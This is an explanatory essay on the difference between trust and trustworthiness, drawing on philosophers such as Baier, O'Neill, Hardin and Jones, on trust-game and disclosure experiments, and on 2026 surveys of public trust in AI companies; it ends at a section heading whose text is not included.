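# Trust and trustworthiness: when to rely on powerful actors, and how to tell whether their interests match the public good

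## What is the difference between trusting an actor and the actor being trustworthy?

Trust is an attitude one party takes towards another. Someone who trusts a babysitter, a bank or a government relies on that party to do something, and accepts that the party is free to let them down. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party. A trustworthy bank is competent and reliably willing to do what its customers rely on it to do. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes hand their savings to swindlers and turn away honest advisers.

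Philosophers came late to the subject of trust. John Locke had written about trust in governments, and lawyers had worked out the duties of trustees. But in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier looked for a general account of the morality of trust and found "a strange silence". The literature since then deals mostly with trust between two people. It applies less easily to banks, health services, companies that build AI systems, and other organisations whose decisions affect millions of people who will never meet anyone in charge. People have to decide when to rely on these organisations, and how much others trust them does not settle that question.

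### What trust consists of

People seldom trust someone in everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Trust* describes the usual form as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Baier prefers a variant in which A trusts B with some valued thing, such as a child or a secret. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of a schoolteacher whom she would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

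A minority of philosophers think "A trusts B" is more basic than "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports their main arguments, which are that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind and that hardly anyone would analyse love or friendship as a three-part relation. That may be right about infants, but the three-part form is more useful for judging an organisation, because "Do you trust your bank?" has no good answer until someone specifies what the bank is being trusted to do. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, remarks that she might trust a bank with her current account but not with her life savings.

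According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A can trust B to do X only if A is able to accept being vulnerable to B and relies on B to be both competent and willing to do X.

Vulnerability means that A stands to lose something if B fails, and that A leaves B some discretion. Baier explains that people accept this because they cannot look after everything they value by themselves, and whoever is well placed to take care of a thing is also well placed to damage it. Past some point, A's efforts to remove the risk also remove the trust. If A lends B a car on the understanding that B will drive straight home, and then secretly follows B the whole way, A is no longer trusting B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that buying extra insurance on the car is different, because insurance limits the damage from a betrayal without making the betrayal less likely.

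Competence covers more than technical skill. To trust B to be honest or caring, A has to think that B knows what honesty or care requires in the situation. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because he takes charge of more than the parents entrusted to him.

Philosophers agree that B must be willing to do X to be trustworthy, but they disagree about whether the motive has to be of a particular kind, such as goodwill or a sense of commitment.

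None of this requires A to feel sure of B. In Richard Holton's account, which many philosophers accept, relying on something means planning on its happening, and people plan on things they have doubts about. A lack of trust is also different from distrust. Someone may decide not to count on a colleague's help simply because the colleague is busy, and most people neither trust nor distrust a company they have never dealt with.

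### Trust and reliance

On the usual view, trust always involves reliance, but people also rely on many things they do not trust, such as alarm clocks and the habits of strangers. Baier distinguishes the two by saying that an actor can betray, or at least let down, people who trust it, but can only disappoint people who merely rely on it. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not owe them punctuality.

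Baier's other example is closer to the position of most people dealing with large organisations. After someone poisons food on the shelves of the local shop, the customers may have to keep buying there. She writes that they still rely on the shop, though they no longer trust it. They now rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, involves a commitment. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague without trusting them. But if the two have agreed to eat together and the colleague brings nothing, the colleague owes an apology for breaking a commitment.

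Some philosophers dispute the view that only agents can betray. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, observes that climbers speak of trusting a rope and that people who have lived through earthquakes speak of no longer trusting the ground. He argues that a second kind of trust consists in no longer asking whether a thing will hold. He adds this to the older accounts and does not suggest that ropes deserve blame. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance that comes before justified belief, which makes it a mistake to define trust as reliance with something added. Nguyen's account probably describes how most people regard their water supply on most days, but it cannot show whether the water company deserves that trust.

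Philosophers also dispute how much the distinction matters for a company or a ministry. The philosopher Karen Jones held that only things with wills can be trusted, and counted firms and government bodies among them. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, doubted that the question is worth much effort. The distinction matters morally for individuals: parents try to raise trustworthy children, but nobody blames a headteacher for letting the pupils out late on a day when a neighbour was relying on their noise as a lunch bell. With groups, she argued, people can explain and justify most of what they do by asking only whether the group is reliable, so they lose little by dropping the distinction. She left open whether groups can be trustworthy in the full sense.

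Her argument seems largely right for practical purposes. A household needs its water company to supply clean water, and whether a failure would count as a betrayal is secondary. Baier's attention to motive is still worth keeping, because the reason an organisation behaves well affects how long it will do so, just as security guards deter poisoners only while they are on duty.

### Four cases

Because trust and trustworthiness vary separately, there are four combinations. The examples are all O'Neill's.

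| | The actor is trustworthy in the matter | The actor is not trustworthy in the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Others trust the actor** | A customer buys socks from a shop that takes returns without asking questions, and the shop keeps to its policy. | Investors hand their savings to Bernard Madoff. |
| **Others do not trust the actor** | Parents refuse the MMR vaccine that health services offer against measles, mumps and rubella, in the mistaken belief that it is riskier than measles. | Someone declines to give a letter to a friend who would forget to post it. |

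Trust in the sock shop is well placed. The friend with the letter is competent and honest, and is untrustworthy only because of forgetfulness, so refusing to trust someone in a particular matter doesn't have to imply an accusation.

Madoff was a New York financier whose investment business turned out in 2008 to be a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing clients out of new clients' deposits. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, O'Neill notes that Madoff's victims included "supposedly canny professionals" who had entrusted him with billions. Expertise in finance was evidently not enough to prevent them from trusting someone untrustworthy.

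Trust can be justified and still be misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Justification depends on what the truster has to go on, and well-groundedness depends on what the trusted party is like. Trust can be either one without the other. Someone may carefully choose a person with a long record of reliability who then fails through a fluke, and someone else may carelessly trust a notorious cheat who happens to behave that time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to archery, where a skilled shot can miss and a clumsy one can hit.

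Trust can be misplaced through deception as well as bad luck. O'Neill argues that an untrustworthy actor has to hide the fact, since a false commitment fails if others can easily detect it. The actor may therefore have produced some of the evidence that others use to judge it. Suppose that 95 of 100 fund managers are honest and can show steady returns, and that the other five are thieves who forge equally good records. A client who studies a manager's record before investing runs a 5 per cent risk of choosing a thief, the same as a client who chooses blindly. Clients' trust may well be justified at those odds, but for five in every hundred it is misplaced, and reading the record more closely would not have helped them. They needed evidence that is harder for a thief to produce than for an honest manager. O'Neill is more critical of Madoff's actual investors, whose case she sums up as "too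 much trust".

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Politicians and business leaders often say that the public should trust institutions more. O'Neill calls this "a stupid aim". She would like more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, and in an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?* she describes the task as aligning trust with trustworthiness and mistrust with its absence. A campaign that raised trust across the board would persuade some parents to accept the vaccine, and it would also send more savers to the next Madoff. Whether it did good on balance would depend on how many of the actors concerned deserved the extra trust, which is the thing the campaign left out. (She also doubts that opinion polls are much of a guide to where trust is deserved.)

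People have to judge whether an actor is trustworthy, which O'Neill says depends on whether it is competent in the relevant matter, honest, and reliable. An actor can fail on one of these without failing on the others. In her examples, a forgetful friend fails only on reliability, while friends who sincerely overestimate their abilities fail on competence. In her lecture on audit, she adds motivation to the list. Honesty matters especially when outsiders know little, because they then depend on the actor's own account of its competence and record.

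O'Neill objects to talk of "rebuilding trust" for a similar reason. Trust is something other people give, so an institution cannot rebuild it by its own efforts. It can, however, be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. The sock shop gives such evidence by accepting returns without question, which makes it vulnerable to its customers. O'Neill calls this vulnerability very good evidence, but it is not conclusive, since a Ponzi scheme also returns money on request for as long as new deposits cover the withdrawals.

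One respectable reason to trust someone more than the evidence supports is the hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager who may well misuse it for this reason. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust and disagree about whether it is trust in the full sense. It makes sense in families partly because the parents can take the keys back, and partly because they can recover from losing a car. People who trust an actor stronger than themselves may be unable to take back what they entrusted to it or to recover if it is misused.

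O'Neill accepts that good judgement would not end betrayal. Trust comes without guarantees, so some of it will always be misplaced, and someone who has a guarantee or proof does not need to trust.

### Powerful actors and the public good

A powerful actor is a person or organisation that can greatly affect others who have little ability to challenge it or leave. Size alone does not make an actor powerful in this sense. The only doctor on a remote island has much more power over her patients than a large sock retailer has over its customers, who can easily buy from its many rivals.

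When people have alternatives, their conduct is some guide to whether they trust. For example, those who seriously mistrust the tap water boil it or buy bottled water. When people have no alternative, O'Neill argues, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. A monopoly's millions of customers are therefore not proof of public confidence, since some of them may rely on it without trusting it, like Baier's shoppers after the poisoning.

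Power raises a second problem, about whom an actor is trustworthy *to*. In her Tanner Lectures Baier remarks that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy to one another. In the same way, a company might keep faith with its investors and staff while doing great harm to people who have no dealings with it. To judge a powerful actor one therefore has to ask about the public good, meaning the good of everyone affected by the actor's conduct, including those who cannot reward or punish it. (Economists use "public goods" for something else: things like street lighting, which nobody can easily keep others from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish.)

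"The public good" can mean at least three things: total welfare, with everyone's gains and losses added together; the interests that everyone affected has in common; or whatever a fair procedure, such as an open inquiry or a properly run vote, arrives at.

The readings often agree, but they could conflict for a water authority planning a dam. Suppose a high dam would benefit 10,000 households downstream by 100 units each, while 200 households in the valley would lose 2,000 units each, for a net gain of 600,000. A low dam would benefit the downstream households by 50 units each, while 40 valley households would lose 2,000 each, for a net gain of 420,000. The high dam produces more total welfare. If the losers get no compensation, neither dam serves an interest that everyone shares. An inquiry that gave both groups a fair hearing might choose the low dam, which would make it the public good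 on the third reading. Full compensation would narrow the disagreement, because the downstream households could make up the valley's losses from the high dam and still come out ahead. The inquiry might still prefer the low dam, for instance if it decided that the authority had no right to move 200 families who did not want to sell.

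## Does the trust people give follow trustworthiness?

If people mostly trusted those who deserve it, an outsider could learn a lot about an actor from how many others trust it. Economists and psychologists have tested this idea in laboratories, where they can measure both how much people trust others and how well those others honor that trust. Pollsters have measured trust in real institutions, including AI companies, but polls cannot measure whether those institutions deserve it.

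### The trust game

The usual laboratory measure of trust comes from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two strangers in separate rooms each receive $10. The sender chooses how much of her $10 to pass on, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then chooses how much to give back. If the sender passes on *s* dollars and gets *r* dollars back, she finishes with 10 − *s* + *r*, and the receiver finishes with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. The sender gains only if *r* is larger than *s*, so the receiver has to return more than a third of the tripled sum.

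The pair play once and never learn each other's identity, so the receiver need not worry about reputation or punishment. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the sender would send nothing and the receiver would return nothing.

According to EconPort's handbook entry on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 senders passed on some money, and the average was $5.16. Receivers gave back $4.66 on average, so trusting cost the senders an average of about 50 cents. Receivers differed widely, and senders could not tell which kind they had. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than their partners had sent.

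Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. Senders now passed on $5.36 on average, only 20 cents more than before, but receivers returned $6.46, so senders gained $1.10. The amounts sent and returned were also more closely related, so knowing how the earlier group had behaved may have helped people decide how much to trust. The samples were small, and the rise in repayments was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, receivers seem to have become a good deal more trustworthy, while the average level of trust hardly changed.

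Senders lost money on average in the first round, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, report the same result in many later studies. They remark that people who saw the game purely as an investment would "keep making bad investments". Some senders probably have other motives, such as generosity, in which case the amount they send is a poor measure of what they expect back.

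*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended on whether the experimenters paid players at random and whether the partner was real or simulated. Receivers' trustworthiness depended instead on how much the experimenters multiplied the money sent, whether each person played both roles, and whether the players were students. Changing the situation can therefore raise trust without making anyone more trustworthy.

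### Spotting liars

Senders in the trust game know nothing about their partners. In ordinary life, people can usually watch and listen to someone before deciding whether to trust them, and many believe they can tell when a person is lying.

People are only slightly better than chance at telling strangers' lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people, who judged statements without training or equipment. Half of the statements in such experiments are usually true, so guessing gives 50 per cent correct answers. The participants averaged 54 per cent. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard.

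Given 100 truths and 100 lies, judges like these would believe 61 of the truths and 53 of the lies. About 54 per cent of the statements they believed would be true, barely more than the 50 per cent expected if they picked statements at random.

Lies are rarer in most real settings, so most of the people someone suspects of lying may be honest. Suppose a saver interviews the 100 fund managers described earlier, 95 of them honest and five of them thieves. If the laboratory rates carried over, the saver would turn away about two thieves and 37 honest managers.

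Experience doesn't seem to help people spot lies much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual scores. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and the best judges scored about 75 per cent, no better than the luckiest guessers would have done.

People may misplace their trust partly because they confuse honesty with competence. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between how deceptive and how incompetent a person seems. Polished liars benefit from this, which may help explain how Madoff kept the confidence of financial professionals. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, which can hurt honest people.

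These experiments involve brief encounters between strangers, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the two sides already knew each other. The results are a good reason not to judge a chief executive's honesty by an interview, but they don't show whether people can learn over several years that a colleague or a company is honest.

### What happens when advisers disclose their interests

People who cannot detect dishonesty might still protect themselves if they knew what an adviser stood to gain, so regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people being advised.

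Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

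In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator could read about this incentive in a bold note under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator doesn't know | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator knows |
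|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested values $4 higher when the estimators knew about it. Cain and colleagues give two explanations: the advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The estimators moved further away from the advice, but by less than $2.50, too little to offset the increase. Their average estimate was very close to the true average, but individual estimates were so scattered that the typical error grew.

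The evidence for an effect on advice is stronger than the evidence for an effect on earnings, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment was also flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain therefore ran another experiment with 261 people and real house prices, in which each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advice averaged about $204,000 without a conflict of interest, $236,137 with a hidden one and $255,394 with a disclosed one.

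*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it where they think the norm is to look after themselves. But when Sah repeated a house-price experiment by Cain and colleagues (2011), advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Disclosure had little effect on the estimates, though across the two studies combined, it left the people who received the advice with less money.

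People may keep relying on an adviser even when the disclosure of a conflict of interest lowers their trust. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure could make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit that both sides now knew about.

### Surveys of trust in AI companies

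The most detailed recent surveys of trust in AI companies are American. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Two per cent answered "a great deal", 6 per cent "quite a bit", 25 per cent "some", 38 per cent "not too much" and 21 per cent none. The last two groups total 59 per cent, the same as in August 2024.

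Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbot, published a much larger survey, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI, 15 per cent chose AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Twenty per cent chose the federal government and 43 per cent chose independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject and cites the results alongside its own policy proposals, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of companies like itself.

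In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who trust businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. Among people under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 per cent.

The level of trust depends on the wording. In Pew's survey it is 33 per cent if the answer "some" counts as trust and 8 per cent if it doesn't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

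Many people who distrust the companies still use their products, just as Baier's shoppers relied on suppliers they did not trust after the poisoning. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, so at least 8 per cent of adults must have used them with little or no confidence in the companies. The actual share is probably larger.

The surveys also suggest that trust responds to politics. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), overall distrust stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 only because the parties moved in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats. Axios (2026) reports a similar split over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher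 in 2026. The two groups may have noticed different things, but the same companies can hardly have become both more and less trustworthy.

### Support for outside checks

Americans are much more united about checking the companies' work. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. Asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9 per cent mainly to protect the public.

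It is easy to support a safety measure when the question mentions no drawback, but support was also high in two polls that mentioned slower AI development. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group that favours regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a later poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if development slowed down.

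People support regulating AI despite having little confidence in the regulator. In Pew's survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than lacked confidence in the companies. People may reasonably want two actors they distrust to check each other. They may also have independent experts in mind, whom they trust more than the government or the companies.

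### Is low trust a mistake?

In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of suspicion towards companies, governments and the technology industry. He did not think advertising would help. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, and he agreed that it is fair to criticise AI companies for not yet delivering on their big promises. Ma (2026) reports that he also promised to be honest about the risks in the meantime.

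A cure for cancer would do enormous good, and it would be excellent evidence that the company behind it was competent. It would be weaker evidence that the company was honest, or that it would treat people well when their interests conflicted with its own, because a company could cure a disease and still hide a dangerous fault in another product.

O'Neill questioned talk of a "crisis of trust" more than twenty years earlier. She objects to opinion polls because they record generic attitudes, and distrust of AI companies in general is one such attitude. University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1* summarises her position that a general attitude of suspicion is unjustified and that people should look at the particular reasons for suspicion in each case.

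Verasight's survey gives her some support. The company asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, and 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Many people who express general distrust evidently have no settled view of the specific case.

But low trust can also fit the evidence. Respondents in Anthropic's survey were nearly three times as likely to trust independent experts as AI companies. The question was about trusting them to make decisions, and companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest over how fast to develop it and how much to spend on safety. Cain's estimators lost money because they didn't discount conflicted advice enough. People who can't inspect a company's systems, and who know that it gains from reassuring them, have good reason to withhold trust even if the company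 turns out to be honest.

This defence applies best to people who are withholding trust until they see better evidence, and less well to those who are sure the companies are dishonest. It also does not explain why Republicans and Democrats moved apart. The polls are good evidence that the companies have not convinced the public, but they cannot show whether the companies deserve more trust than they get.

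### The cost of each mistake

People should ask for more evidence when they have more to lose. Let *p* be the probability that an actor is trustworthy, *G* the gain from trusting it if it is, and *L* the loss from trusting it if it isn't, both compared with refusing. Trusting is worthwhile on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose an honest fund manager would turn £100 into £105 and a thief would take all of it. Then *G* is 5, *L* is 100, and the saver should invest only if the chance that the manager is honest is above 95.2 per cent. If 95 in every 100 managers are honest, she should keep her money even though almost all of them deserve her trust, because she would lose 25p on average by investing.

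Refusing to trust can be the more harmful mistake. Parents who turn down the MMR vaccine leave their child exposed to measles, so *G* has to include the illness the vaccine would have prevented. Mistaken refusals are also harder to notice, because a saver who turns away an honest manager may never learn what she missed, while one who trusts a thief eventually finds out. Experiments on control and fines suggest that open suspicion may also make some people behave worse.

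With a powerful actor, the possible gain *G* and the possible loss *L* can both be very large. If an AI company is trustworthy, refusing to rely on it might delay medicines that would save many lives. If it isn't, the harm could be irreversible, and much of it could fall on people who never trusted the company. As *L* grows relative to *G*, the required probability that the company is trustworthy approaches certainty, which public confidence cannot provide, however high it is.

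People can often give partial trust. In the first trust game, 25 of the 30 people who sent money kept some of it back. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes but wants independent experts to test the company's most powerful systems before release limits her risk in much the same way.

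## What motive must a trustworthy actor have?

Philosophers disagree about whether a company's motive for acting well affects how trustworthy it is. Suppose a company discovers that a few of its pacemakers may stop working after eight years, and it warns the patients and pays for replacements instead of keeping quiet. It may do this because it cares about the patients, fears lawsuits, or calculates that a cover-up would cost more in the end, but the patients get new pacemakers in every case.

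### Any motive that works

On the simplest view, a trustworthy actor needs no particular motive. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as an estimate, made before one can check, of the probability that someone will perform a particular action. He wrote that calling someone trustworthy means that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. A company whose executives fear prison is then as trustworthy as one whose executives care about its patients, if both companies are equally likely to announce a fault.

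This is known as a risk-assessment view, and it is attractive because people often need to know nothing else. A saver who somehow knew the probability that a fund manager would return her money could decide whether to invest without asking about his motive.

Jones objects in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that the view makes trustworthiness a useless idea. People may do the same thing out of fear, habit, vanity or kindness. Calling them all trustworthy describes what they tend to do but doesn't explain why they do it or show how to produce more people like them.

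The view is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders usually have to estimate the probability from past conduct. If the pacemaker company announced its last ten faults while a government inspector was reading its complaints file, those announcements are weak evidence of what it will do once the inspector leaves.

### An interest in keeping the relationship

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought people are often trustworthy because they want a relationship to continue. A garage that hopes to keep a driver's business for ten years has a reason of its own to be honest about what her car needs. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, which he explained as "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests" in a 2002 book quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust.

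Hardin thought that trust requires more than predictable behaviour. A gunman can predict what his victim will do, but Farrell reports in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that Hardin denied that trust applies when one person holds a gun to another's head. According to Faulkner's *The Problem of Trust*, Hardin also did not think that Kant's neighbours trusted Kant, because Kant did not keep his regular habits out of concern for their interests.

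Hardin's account suits dealings between people who know little about each other except where their interests lie, and most customers of a large company are in that position. It also doesn't require anyone to be unselfish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but they don't know about the daydreams, so he can ignore that interest without putting the relationship at risk. He serves enough of their other interests to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would surely disagree if they knew why he employed them.

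Hardin could reply that people trust others only in certain matters. As Jones points out, someone who wants to keep a relationship going needs to serve only the interests the other person counts on him to serve. If the women count on their employer for fair pay and safe working conditions, he may be trustworthy about pay and safety. But the case still exposes a weakness in Hardin's account, because a wish to keep a relationship going gives an actor much less reason to avoid harms it can hide than harms the other party would notice. The pacemaker company might give excellent service to keep the relationship going while secretly selling its patients' medical records.

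Relationships also end, as in Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov has a profitable arrangement with an army officer to make private use of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. Jones concludes that Trifonov was never trustworthy, because he cared about the officer's reliance on him only as a sign of where his profit lay. Hardin can say that Trifonov was trustworthy until the relationship lost its value. Hardin's account helps the officer see that he should worry before his transfer comes through, but Jones's is the better guide to whether he can safely leave money with Trifonov for good.

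### Goodwill

Baier thought that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, rather than on their habits, their fear, or any other motive compatible with ill will. Her best argument is that this explains why trust can end in betrayal. If a customer relied only on a shopkeeper's greed, and the shopkeeper then found it more profitable to let her down, she could complain of bad luck or bad judgement but hardly of betrayal. Goodwill also seems to be what the sexist employer lacks.

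One actor can have both motives. Baier writes that the shoppers who rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits may also trust him to want them to come to no harm, at least as long as this doesn't interfere with those profits. While both motives lead him to act the same way, the customers can't tell how strong his goodwill is.

The philosopher Richard Holton replied with the case of a confidence trickster. The trickster might tell a kind passer-by that he has lost his wallet and needs the train fare home. He relies on her goodwill for his plan to work, but he doesn't trust her, so trust must involve more than relying on someone's goodwill. Another philosopher, Zac Cogley, suggested that people who trust also believe the other person owes them goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe. Holton's case is a serious problem for defining trust, but it matters less for judging whether an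 actor is trustworthy, since the passer-by may well deserve trust even though the trickster doesn't trust her.

A bigger problem for judging companies is that goodwill may be unnecessary. Baier herself mentions trusting enemy soldiers not to fire on people who have put down their weapons and raised a white flag. She allows that the goodwill may be minimal, but it is hard to say how little is enough. If goodwill means friendly feeling, few soldiers have any for the enemy, and few engineers have any for patients they will never meet. Jones, who once defended a goodwill account and later gave it up, complains that if goodwill also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes "a meaningless catch all" for any decent motive.

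Goodwill can also go wrong, as it did with Baier's babysitter and the purple nursery. The managers of the pacemaker company might hide the fault because they sincerely want to spare thousands of patients the worry.

### Being counted on

Jones replaced goodwill with a more specific motive, responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. People, unlike rivers, can notice that someone else's plans depend on them and treat this as a reason to come through. On her definition, B is trustworthy to A in some area if B is competent in it and would take the fact that A is counting on B as a compelling reason to act. Other reasons can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily.

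People can have different reasons for caring that others count on them. A friend may care out of affection and a doctor out of professional conscience. Jones excludes fear as a motive. Suppose a man is afraid of a woman who depends on him, and he learns that nobody will punish him for letting her down this time. He still fears her in general, but her dependence on him no longer gives him any reason to act. Jones excludes self-interest on the same grounds. Applying her test to the pacemaker company would require hearing its managers discuss the recall. If someone says that 3,000 patients depend on these devices, the others may treat that as a reason to act, or they may use it only to estimate legal costs.

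This account has the advantage of not requiring affection, shared values or a lasting relationship, so strangers in a large city can be trustworthy to one another. Jones thinks that most people are "almost trustworthy" in a great many matters: they see that others depend on them, but give this too little weight when it conflicts with something else they want. Removing the conflict of interest can be enough to make them trustworthy. Cain's coin-jar experiment fits this idea, since advisers without a conflict of interest suggested much lower values than advisers with one.

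The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that people can respond to someone's reliance on them only if they know about it, yet people are constantly trusted without knowing it. This may not matter much for a manufacturer, which knows that patients rely on its products even if it doesn't know their names.

A more serious objection is that people can count on others for things they have no right to expect. In Hawley's leftover lunch example, the colleague betrays nobody by bringing less food one day, even if she knows that someone has come to count on it. Jones's partial reply is that people also want others to signal accurately what they can be counted on for. She calls this "rich trustworthiness" and notes that certification boards and watchdogs can help with it. A signal from the colleague would spare the other person a surprise, but it would not explain why that person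 had no claim to the food.

### Keeping commitments

Hawley's explanation is that the colleague never made a commitment to provide lunch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, the relevant commitments may be explicit or implicit, and may come with a job. People are trustworthy in some respect if they act in line with the commitment, "regardless of motive". Commitments give Hawley a way to separate trust from reliance, which Gambetta lacks, but neither of them requires a good motive.

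The account also explains distrust. Someone may distrust a careless colleague, without suspecting him of ill will, because he has taken on a task and will probably not do it properly. The account is also convenient for judging companies, because they put many of their commitments in writing. Patients can more easily find out whether the pacemaker company has undertaken to report faults than what its directors feel.

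Andrew Kirton objects that people sometimes trust others to *break* a commitment. His example is an enlisted man in the navy whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe on lifeboats, while he and others were struggling in the water. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but he trusted them to ignore it. When they obeyed it and nearly let him drown, he felt betrayed. Hawley might answer that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to help whoever was in most danger. But if implicit commitments can be that broad, it is hard to tell in advance what anyone is committed to.

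An engineer at the pacemaker company could face a similar conflict if she had signed a confidentiality agreement that the public would want her to break. Companies also choose many of their own commitments, so one that promises very little can keep its promises and still do a good deal of harm.

### Good character

Nancy Nyquist Potter thinks that full trustworthiness is a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes it from "specific" trustworthiness, which someone may show in one relationship but not in others. Fully trustworthy people take good care of what others entrust to them, neither too much nor too little, because of the sort of people they are. This would explain why they are so dependable. Their conduct doesn't depend on a particular friendship or advantage, and it extends to everyone, so Potter's account connects trustworthiness to the public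 good more closely than the others do.

Jones replies with the case of a spy who has joined the command of a genocidal army on behalf of the resistance. Both sides are counting on her, and she can be trustworthy to the resistance only by being untrustworthy to the army. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue, because being trustworthy to one person can require letting another down. Honesty never requires an honest person to lie, though justice may. Potter could say that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense, toward the army, and is still a trustworthy person.

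That reply may save Potter's definition, but it would not help a company decide what to do. If the pacemaker company's investors are counting on a dividend and its patients are counting on a recall, the company can't decide which group to disappoint on the basis of good character alone. It also needs a view about whose claims come first.

### The wish to be well thought of

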